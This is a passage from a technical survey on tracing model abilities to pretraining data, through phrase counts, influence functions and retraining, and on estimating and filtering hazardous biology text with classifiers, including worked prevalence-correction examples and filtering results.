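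The filters left some unwanted text in every dataset. Even the 8-billion-parameter model trained on "English only" could translate from languages written in the Latin alphabet, possibly because it learned efficiently from the little foreign text that remained. With only two model sizes, it's hard to say how far the trend continues. But if it holds for other skills, a low count of direct examples is less reassuring for a large model than for a small one.

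### Parallel sentences at successive checkpoints

A total count of examples doesn't show when a model encountered them. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 37 billion tokens in nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints. They then searched the text leading up to 51 of those checkpoints for parallel sentences, which are translations of each other.

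Some sentences, such as "Click here for more", are similar to many others in any language. To avoid false matches, the researchers divided the similarity of two sentences by their average similarity to their nearest neighbours, and required a result above 1.15. For example, two sentences with a similarity of 0.8 count as a match if their average similarity to their neighbours is 0.6, which gives 1.33, but not if it is 0.75, which gives 1.07.

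The rate of parallel sentences ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish. These rates stayed about the same throughout training. They aren't comparable with PaLM's, because the two sentences in a pair could come from different documents.

The model's ability to translate single words developed much less evenly. At first it mostly repeated the word it was supposed to translate or copied one from the examples in the prompt. It began to translate words that shared no tokens with their translations only after about 11 billion tokens of training. By the end, it translated 32.1% of words correctly. An ability can therefore appear only partway through training even when the supply of examples is steady.

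Körner and colleagues also tried to predict when the model would first translate each word correctly. They used three running totals: how often the source word had appeared, how often its translation had appeared, and how often the two had appeared within 150 characters of each other. Together, these explained only 8.7% of the variation. Entity counts are also poor at predicting a model's answer to any single question, so this result doesn't show that counts work worse for translation than for facts.

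### Written instructions

Written instructions are also fairly easy to recognize. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, started with 980,000 web pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials or how-to guides. GPT-4.1 extracted each page's goal and steps, and further filters removed procedures that were trivial, incoherent or tied to a particular website or product. This left 351,162 procedures, on subjects from glazing nuts to selling a share of an apartment. GPT-4.1 fees for the whole process totalled $5,717.

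The researchers also tested how much repeated exposure to a page helps a model give that page's instructions. They trained two Olmo 3 models on another 10 billion tokens, in which some pages appeared once and others up to ten times. They then gave each model a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps, and asked for the procedure. An AI judge checked whether the answer had a critical failure, such as a missing step that would prevent someone from reaching the goal.

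| Times the page appeared | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters: perplexity of the page | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters: procedures without a critical failure | 14.0% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| 32 billion parameters: perplexity of the page | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 32 billion parameters: procedures without a critical failure | 33.3% | 39.3% | 39.4% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

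Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a value of 1 means perfect prediction. After ten repetitions, both models could predict the pages almost word for word, but the procedures they wrote were no better than after one repetition. The larger model also wrote far better procedures without seeing a page than the smaller one did after seeing it ten times.

The zero in the table refers only to this extra training, and some of the pages may also have been in the pretraining data. The result still fits the evidence that repeating a document soon stops helping. It doesn't show whether ten different pages about the same procedure would help more than one.

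### Task-grams

Many skills don't have a form as recognizable as a translation or a list of steps. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, developed a method that needs only examples of a task with correct answers. It uses task-grams, pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from the input and one from the output. For translation into Spanish, one such pair is "results of the vote" and "resultados de la votación".

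The method works like this:

1. List the n-grams in each input and its correct output, and keep the pairs whose embeddings are similar enough.
2. Count how many training documents contain both phrases of a pair, and how often the input phrase occurs.
3. Divide the first count by the second to estimate how likely the output phrase is, given the input phrase.
4. Compare this estimate with the probability that the language model gives the output phrase when it does the task.

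If "results of the vote" occurred 1,000 times and 40 documents contained both phrases, for example, the estimate would be 0.04. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between the two sets of probabilities distributional memorization:

distributional memorization = ρ(log P_corpus, log P_model)

ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the model ranks the output phrases in the same order as the corpus counts do, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. A model can have a high ρ without having memorized any passage word for word.

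Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and their training corpus, the Pile.

| Task | Distributional memorization | In larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | Above 0.35 with 3-grams | Rises |
| MMLU, subjects that mainly need knowledge | Above 0.25 with 3-grams | Falls |
| MMLU, subjects that mainly need reasoning | Weaker with 3-grams | Falls |
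| Translation between European languages | Not significant | More phrase pairs that are in no training document |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Not significant | The rankings disagree more |

The researchers conclude that models rely on memorization for factual questions and on generalization for translation and reasoning. The factual result fits the entity counts well. The conclusion about reasoning is less secure, because the method treats a lack of correlation as a sign of generalization. A correlation could also be missing because the phrases poorly measure what the task requires. For example, a document can teach the division needed for a problem about sharing apples even if no phrase from the question appears near a phrase from the answer.

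The models were also weak at mathematics. Pythia solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so for some of the analysis the researchers instead measured how closely its working resembled the correct working.

More exposure was still associated with better performance on all four tasks, at least in models with more than 410 million parameters. For translation, this was based on a comparison of six languages, where models scored higher on languages with more phrase pairs in the Pile. But those languages probably had more text of every kind. In PaLM's data, the number of instances in a language and the number containing translations had a correlation of 0.94, so comparing languages can hardly separate the effect of translations from the effect of more text overall.

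A change of wording could affect the results, as a change of label could for PaLM. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for TriviaQA using phrases that were either common or rare in the training data. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model got 36.4% right with common phrases and 29.8% with rare ones. On GSM8K, the model did slightly better with rare phrases, but its accuracy was only about 3% either way.

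### How influence functions work

Counting phrases requires guessing which phrases matter. An influence function instead starts from the model's answer and estimates how that answer's probability would change if a particular document had slightly more weight in training. Measuring a document's effect exactly would require retraining the model with and without it, which takes far too much compute to do for millions of documents.

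The estimate uses gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how fast some quantity changes as that parameter increases. The basic formula is:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

- ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss on the document, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. Training on the document moves the parameters in the direction that reduces this loss.
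- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks changes that would make the model much worse at predicting the rest of the data.
- ∇f is the gradient of the log-probability of the answer. It converts the change in parameters into a change in the answer's probability.

If a model has one parameter, and ∇L is −2, H is 4 and ∇f is 3, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. This is positive, so giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely. If H were 40, because changing the parameter would sharply raise the loss on the other documents, the influence would be only 0.15.

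For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 quintillion entries. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) approximates H with EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent. It includes only the parameters in the feed-forward layers and holds the attention layers, which move information between tokens, fixed. It also compresses the gradients of the questions to fit more of them in memory.

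Even with these shortcuts, ranking a whole pretraining corpus for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining the model. Ruis and colleagues therefore sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens, spread across all of pretraining.

### Influential documents for facts and for reasoning

Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model's mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the slope between two points. The larger model's covered slopes and linear equations. The researchers chose types of mathematical problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and factual questions that they got right half the time.

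The first analysis tested whether the same documents influenced different questions. For most pairs of factual questions, a document's influence on one was uncorrelated with its influence on the other. For questions that needed the same mathematical procedure, the influence scores were usually correlated, even though the numbers in the questions differed. The correlation was strongest for questions about slopes in the larger model.

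Similar wording could also cause such a correlation. To check, the researchers repeated the test with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. The original correlation seemed to come partly from how the models laid out their steps, but mostly from the procedure.

They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%. They found the answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's questions were more obscure. For mathematical questions, they found answers only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found the result of at least one step in documents outside the top 500.

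The influential documents for the slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, either in code or in mathematical notation. At least one such document was among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model, and for all 20 in the larger one. The same documents appeared repeatedly, with eight of them accounting for 51 appearances in the larger model.

Individual documents also usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn a procedure from many documents that apply it, rather than looking up each answer. On that view, the useful measure for a mathematical question is the number of documents that teach the method, almost none of which will contain the answer.

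### What influence adds to a count

An influence score estimates whether a document affected an answer, whereas a count only shows that a kind of text is in the corpus. Ranking documents by influence can also turn up ones that nobody would have thought to search for. Some of the influential documents for factual questions gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese. For the mathematical questions, posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected by chance.

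Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches, using a simpler estimate of influence that leaves out H. Documents containing both phrases of a task-gram influenced the matching test answer more than documents containing only the output phrase. This is some evidence that task-grams identify useful documents, although the researchers sampled only about 50 documents for each test example.

But an influential document doesn't necessarily teach the fact or skill being tested. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which documents influenced a factual answer without stating the fact. Such a document may only make a certain kind of answer more likely, for example by teaching the model to answer questions about birthplaces with the name of a city. Researchers who have influence scores therefore still need to read the documents to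 find out what they teach.

Another weakness is that the sample might have missed a few rare documents that the models used for the mathematical questions, leaving only weakly influential ones. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant and influence was correlated across questions. It also seems unlikely that models would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. But Ruis and colleagues can't rule out that the sample missed such documents, and they didn't examine the models' fine-tuning data.

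### Checking influence scores by retraining

The best test of an influence score is to remove documents and retrain. Ruis and colleagues did this with fine-tuning data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random, or the same number chosen by comparing gradients without H. That supports the method, but fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

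Removing influential documents from pretraining data can have little effect on the behavior they influence. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small Pythia model. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores for toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. The scores had mixed together toxic passages, common words such as "the", and odd tokens in harmless text. Penalizing the model for learning specific tokens, instead of removing documents, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

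Adding up document scores can also greatly understate what a group of documents contributes. If 50 documents teach the same method, removing all of them removes the skill, but removing any one may change nothing, so each gets a small score. Matlin and colleagues warn that summed document scores don't equal the effect of the group.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested influence scores on a skill whose training data they controlled completely. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training problems included multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying, which was the test. The synthetic text came in four forms:

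- worked examples, in the same format as the test
- single facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176
- explanations in ordinary sentences
- short programs with the result of each line.

Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through the training steps the model actually took and calculates how a small change in a document's weight would have affected the result, without approximating H. To check the scores, the researchers removed groups of documents, retrained the model, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

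The method failed over the full training run of the smaller model. The numbers grew until 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their growth fixed the overflow, but the scores' correlation with retraining was only about 0.2, close to chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

Even accurate scores applied only to one training run. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks of text was almost uncorrelated with the old one (correlations between −0.01 and 0.09). However, the pattern across the four forms of arithmetic stayed the same, with worked examples and single facts always overrepresented among the most influential blocks.

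These were very small models, and Ruis and colleagues used a different method, so the results don't directly test their scores. But the results do suggest that conclusions about kinds of documents are more trustworthy than conclusions about particular ones. In another training run, mathematical questions may well still draw on code and worked procedures, but perhaps not on the same eight documents about slopes.

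### Influential text can be unhelpful

Lee and colleagues found that worked examples and single facts were overrepresented by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6 among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. A block is harmful if removing it would improve the model's predictions on the test. A block with a large influence can therefore help or harm predictions, and the effects within one kind of text may largely cancel out. Ruis and colleagues also found that code was overrepresented at both ends of their rankings.

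To see which forms of arithmetic the model needed, Lee and colleagues went back to a checkpoint that solved 17 of the 200 test problems. They continued training from there, leaving out a different form each time but always removing the same amount of text. The results are averages of three runs.

| Text removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
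| Single facts | 126 |
| Short programs | 139 |
| Explanations in sentences | 144 |

Without worked examples, the model solved none of the problems, although the other three forms contained the same operations. Some of this effect must come from the format, because only the worked examples looked like the test. A model that could do the arithmetic but didn't know how to lay out the answer would also have scored zero, so the experiment can't distinguish learning the arithmetic from learning the format.

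Removing the short programs made little difference here, but training on code helped in another experiment. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either dataset, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model trained first on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the one trained first on web text solved 26. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar effect in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Training first on abstract data generated by simple procedures improved their later performance on ordinary language, code and informal mathematics.

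A search for arithmetic would have found nothing in either first-stage dataset, yet training on one of them left the model much better prepared to learn arithmetic. Even a complete count of the documents that teach a procedure would therefore miss text that makes the procedure easier to learn.

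## Using classifiers to estimate how much hazardous text a corpus holds

The methods described so far start from a particular question, fact or skill. To estimate how much of a corpus concerns a whole hazardous subject, researchers use a classifier, a program that labels each document as hazardous or harmless. The classifier can flag many times more documents than are actually hazardous, so its output is easy to misread.

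### Scores and thresholds

Developers usually train the classifier on labelled examples. It then gives each new document a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags the document if the score is above a chosen threshold. Because it has to process billions of documents, it is normally a small model, sometimes with a keyword list that filters the documents first.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) split long documents into chunks and flag a document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This can catch a hazardous passage in an otherwise harmless document, but it also makes false alarms more likely for long documents. If 1% of harmless chunks score above the threshold and the errors are independent, a harmless document with 20 chunks has an 18% chance of being flagged.

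The flagged share depends heavily on the filter's settings. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged 8.42% of their pretraining documents, while a two-stage version, which removed a document only if a second classifier also flagged it, removed 0.94%. Sometimes developers choose the share in advance. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual model, removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, so that figure doesn't measure how many of each language's documents were toxic. The keyword filter in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data as discussing AI, but it was designed to miss as little as possible, even if that meant more false alarms.

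*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a paper on estimating prevalence with ready-made classifiers, warns against both counting the items that score above a threshold and adding up the scores as if they were probabilities. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the document is hazardous, especially if the classifier was trained on a different kind of text.

### The prevalence correction

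Two measures describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hazardous documents that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless documents that it leaves unflagged. The flagged documents are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives:

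flagged share = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing then gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, where the same problem arises.

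Suppose that 0.1% of a corpus is hazardous, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a million documents, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1.1% of the corpus, and 92% of what it flags is harmless. Harmless documents are so common that wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. In a collection of 9.7 billion documents, the size of Olmo 3's web collection after deduplication, counting the flagged documents would give an estimate of 106 million hazardous documents when the true number was 9.7 million.

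The correction recovers the true figure: (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

A flagged share isn't always too high. Lee and colleagues show that it overstates the prevalence when the prevalence is below this level, and understates it above:

(1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For the example classifier, the level is 0.01 ÷ 0.11, or about 9%. Text about weapons surely makes up much less than 9% of a general web corpus, so the flagged share will normally be too high.

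### Why the correction struggles with rare text

The formula gives the right answer only if the error rates are right, and for a rare category the estimate of specificity has to be extremely accurate. If the researcher in the example believed the specificity was 99.1% instead of 99%, the estimated share of hazardous text would double to 0.21%, and at 98.9% it would fall below zero.

Few studies measure specificity that precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs taken from peer reviews were similar. Its AI judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. If the judge flagged less than 3.2% of the pairs, the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero. With three errors in 94, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from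 about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty may be tolerable for a common category, but it would make the estimate useless for one that makes up 0.1% of a corpus.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the error range. When the corpus is huge and the category rare, it reduces to approximately:

standard error = √(specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

m is the number of harmless documents in the hand-labelled test set. With 1,000 of them, the standard error in the example is 0.35 percentage points, so the 95% range is the estimate plus or minus 0.7 points. Narrowing that margin to 0.1 points would take about 48,000 harmless documents, and the range would still run from zero to 0.2%. Labelling more hazardous documents would hardly help, because uncertainty about the classifier's sensitivity adds very little to the error when the category is rare.

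*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. When the denominator is zero, the classifier flags hazardous and harmless documents at the same rate, so its output contains no information about the prevalence.

The error rates must also apply to the corpus being measured. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify 3 million web pages as safe, toxic or "topical" (discussing a harmful subject without promoting harm). On 491 pages labelled by experts, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it called toxic were toxic. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged around 5% of the non-toxic pages. But it called only 2.1% to 4.1% of the web pages toxic, so the correction would put the prevalence of toxic pages at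 zero.

That can't be right. Mendu and colleagues deliberately filled the test set with pages on sensitive subjects, which are harder to classify than shop or recipe pages. The specificity on ordinary pages must be much higher, but this test set can't be used to measure it. Mendu and colleagues report the flagged shares as the prevalence, without a correction.

### Estimating prevalence from a hand-labelled sample

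A researcher can avoid the need for a separate test set by labelling documents from the corpus itself, some from the flagged part and some from the rest:

prevalence = F × a + (1 − F) × b

F is the flagged share, a is the hazardous share of the flagged sample, and b is the hazardous share of the unflagged sample. For the corpus in the example, the results might look like this:

| Part of the corpus | Documents labelled | Hazardous | 95% range within that part | Contribution to the prevalence |
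|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (1.089%) | 500 | 41 | 6–11% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Not flagged (98.911%) | 2,000 | 0 | 0–0.15% | 0–0.15% |

Adding the two contributions gives a cautious range of 0.07% to 0.27%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged part, where a sample of 2,000 documents contained no hazardous ones. As a rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the sample size, which is 0.15% here. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would require checking 30,000 unflagged documents and finding no hazardous ones.

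The classifier narrows the range only somewhat. If the researcher labelled 2,500 documents at random and found three hazardous ones, the range would be 0.02% to 0.35%. A better plan is to sort the unflagged documents by score and label more of those just below the threshold, where missed hazardous documents are likely to be. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses a classifier to sort comments into bins for this kind of estimate, but the toxic comments it treats as rare make up 5.9% of its data, nearly 60 times the prevalence in the example.

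Many checks cover only the documents a filter flagged. *mOSCAR* (2024), which presents a multilingual web corpus, reports a manual check of 1,000 documents in each of two languages, all removed by its toxic-word filter. The check found 568 documents with toxic content. The paper doesn't make clear whether that is out of 1,000 or 2,000, but either way many of the removed documents were harmless. The check doesn't measure how many toxic documents the filter missed.

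The labels for the unflagged part also have to come from people, or at least from a method other than the classifier. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, used one classifier both to select training documents and to divide up some of the test documents, and it acknowledges that the two may share blind spots. If one classifier both counted the hazardous text and labeled the text used to check that count, any subject it didn't recognize would be missing from both.

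### Anthropic's filtering study

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers tried five kinds of classifier, some in more than one version, to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in pretraining data. They then removed this information and trained new models from scratch.

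| Classifier | How it identifies harmful text | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text | Low enough to scan the whole corpus |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what counts as harmful | Too high to scan the whole corpus |
| Holdout loss | Compares two models, one of which has been given harmful text, and flags documents that this model predicts much better | High, because it also uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
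| FastText | A simple program that learns from single words and pairs of words | Far lower than the small language model |
| Named entities | Measures how densely a document mentions names from a list | Lowest |

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. For harmful documents, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful answered questions from WMDP. For harmless ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered biology and chemistry questions from MMLU. They then calculated each classifier's F1 score, except for the named-entity list, which was meant to catch only some kinds of harm:

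F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94.

These scores don't show how the classifiers would perform on a real corpus, where harmful text is much rarer. The classifier in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would also have an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that was half hazardous. On the corpus with a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be only 8% and its F1 would fall to 0.15.

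Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier, either alone or with a second classifier. Letting either the fine-tuned classifier or the named-entity list flag a document brought no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted classifier as a second stage gave worse results, even though it had the highest F1. The model trained on that filtered data did slightly better on harmful questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

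They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. A real document might be a long paper or a forum thread, while the synthetic ones were all answers to exam-style questions. They also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, and easier to learn from labelled examples. The experiment doesn't test these explanations separately, but it shows that the ranking of classifiers on synthetic documents can be a poor guide to their ranking on real ones.

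The final comparison used the fine-tuned classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.939. The filtered dataset was drawn from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an error of 0.4 points on each figure. Performance did not drop significantly on the harmless tests, which covered science, general knowledge, mathematics, code and prose.

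The post calls this a 33% reduction, although accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The calculation leaves out the 25% expected from guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

Measuring from chance makes sense because removing knowledge shouldn't push a model below chance. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the two scores correspond to knowing about 12% of the answers before filtering and 8% after. But the score before filtering was so close to chance that small errors matter, and the error ranges of the two scores allow a reduction anywhere from 25% to 41%. It's also unclear how well the result would apply to a model that knew most of the answers.

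The post doesn't give the share of the corpus that the filter removed, or the classifier's sensitivity or specificity on real documents. A reader would need all three to work out how much of the corpus was hazardous. The researchers reviewed samples of flagged documents and found that they matched the intended subject, but they don't report reviewing unflagged ones. The knowledge that remained could therefore have come from harmful documents that the classifier missed or from ordinary science.

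### Where the hazardous category begins

A prevalence estimate also depends on what counts as hazardous. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biology into three tiers and uses them to test whether models refuse dangerous questions and still answer harmless ones. Fifteen experts wrote the 542 prompts.

| Tier | What it covers | Prompts | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very narrow set of topics with the highest risk | 249 | Remove from pretraining data, and refuse to answer |
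| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | 149 | Allow for verified scientists |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including general information about risky subjects | 144 | Allow for everyone |

The number of prompts in each tier doesn't reflect how common that kind of text is. The highest-risk tier has the most prompts, but Marshall and colleagues describe it as a tiny proportion of biomedical knowledge. They don't measure how common any tier is in a corpus.

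Made-up figures can show why the choice of category matters. Suppose a narrow category makes up 0.001% of a corpus, a wider one 0.1%, and one that includes related biology 5%. Suppose also that each category has its own classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Category | True prevalence | Flagged share | Share of flagged documents outside the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.001% | 1.00% | 99.9% |
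| Wider | 0.1% | 1.09% | 92% |
| Including related biology | 5% | 5.45% | 17% |

The wider category is 100 times as common as the narrow one, but the flagged shares are almost identical because nearly all the flags are false alarms. The text that Marshall and colleagues most want removed is therefore the hardest to measure. They also describe the line between safe and dangerous knowledge as a gradient, and they acknowledge that the classification involves subjective judgment, even though several experts had to approve each prompt.

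Changing the definition of hazardous text can change which corpus appears to hold the most. Mendu and colleagues found that Common Crawl had the highest share of toxic pages (4.1%) but the lowest share of topical ones (3.4%). FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, had a slightly lower share of toxic pages (3.9%) but about three times the share of topical ones (10.6%), partly because it contained more news and health pages.

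A broad category may include text that isn't about the target subject but still matters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to keep biology out of a small model trained on Wikipedia. When they removed only biology articles, the model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered one. When they also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it needed 92 million, so text on those neighbouring subjects seems to have helped the model a little with biology.

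A text's topic is an imperfect guide to how the text affects a model trained on it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note this limitation in their own classifier, which identifies medical knowledge. Some medical text may do little for a model's medical ability, and some text without medical knowledge may improve it. Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels based on how much each type of pathogen data is expected to contribute to dangerous capabilities when used for training. These levels are closer to what a safety researcher wants to know, but assigning them still requires predicting that contribution.

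The estimate also depends on whether the classifier labels whole documents or individual tokens. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. A classifier that labels whole documents could have missed all of those phrases. Rathi and Radford's method labels individual tokens, so it can count a medical sentence in a gardening article without counting the rest.

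### Other languages

A classifier's error rates can vary greatly between languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a classifier for harmful requests, reports that a version trained only on English missed far more harmful prompts once they were translated. When the developers added translations of only the harmful examples, the classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". They fixed this by including both harmful and harmless examples in every language.

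Those were short requests, but a classifier for pretraining documents could fail in the same ways. A researcher would need to estimate prevalence separately for each language, using labelled samples from each, and then weight each estimate by that language's share of the corpus. Mendu and colleagues studied only English, and Marshall and colleagues haven't yet tested prompts in other languages.

### Hazards that no single document contains

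Some of the knowledge a person needs in a laboratory is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and seldom write it down. Text can contain some of it, for example in advice on why an experiment failed, but a classifier can only count the part that has been written. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 models. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, although there were signs of benefit on some steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The result is still a reason not to treat the amount of hazardous text in a corpus as a measure of what a model's users could do.

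Documents that are harmless individually can also reveal hazardous information when combined. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then name the city as Paris and answer questions about it. If the city's identity were hazardous, a classifier that labelled every document correctly would still report a prevalence of zero, because no single distance identifies the city.

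Both Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, suggest selecting documents by their estimated influence on a dangerous capability instead of by subject. In principle, this could find hints scattered across a corpus, but each hint may have only a small influence, and influence scores for individual documents have so far been unreliable over full training runs.

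## Training models with the text removed or added

Counts, searches and classifiers can show that a corpus contains relevant text, but not that the text caused a test score. Establishing the cause requires controlled training, in which a researcher trains two models that differ only in whether their corpus contains the text, then gives both the same test.

The comparison depends on how closely the two models match in everything except the text removed or added. In Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment, the model trained without the text also had less training. More recent studies replace the text they remove, so that both models train on the same number of tokens. Chance is harder to deal with, because two runs on the same data can produce slightly different scores. Researchers could measure this variation by repeating each run, but few have the resources. O'Brien and colleagues report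 that one run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 high-end GPUs. *Alignment Pretraining* reports about 20,000 GPU-hours for one of its runs, and its researchers didn't have the resources to repeat any of them with a different random seed.

### Filtering biology out of a language model

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion, a midtraining phase, mixed web pages with academic papers, Wikipedia and examples of instructions. After this training, the unfiltered model scored above 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so there was some knowledge that filtering could keep a model from learning.

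The first filter flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the subjects that WMDP tests. On a labelled test set that included web pages, this filter caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The second filter, a classifier, checked the flagged documents and cleared some of them.

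The researchers combined the list and the classifier in two main ways. The strong filter removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced removals there to 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same.

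| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without the questions that are easiest to guess | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, cloze format | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

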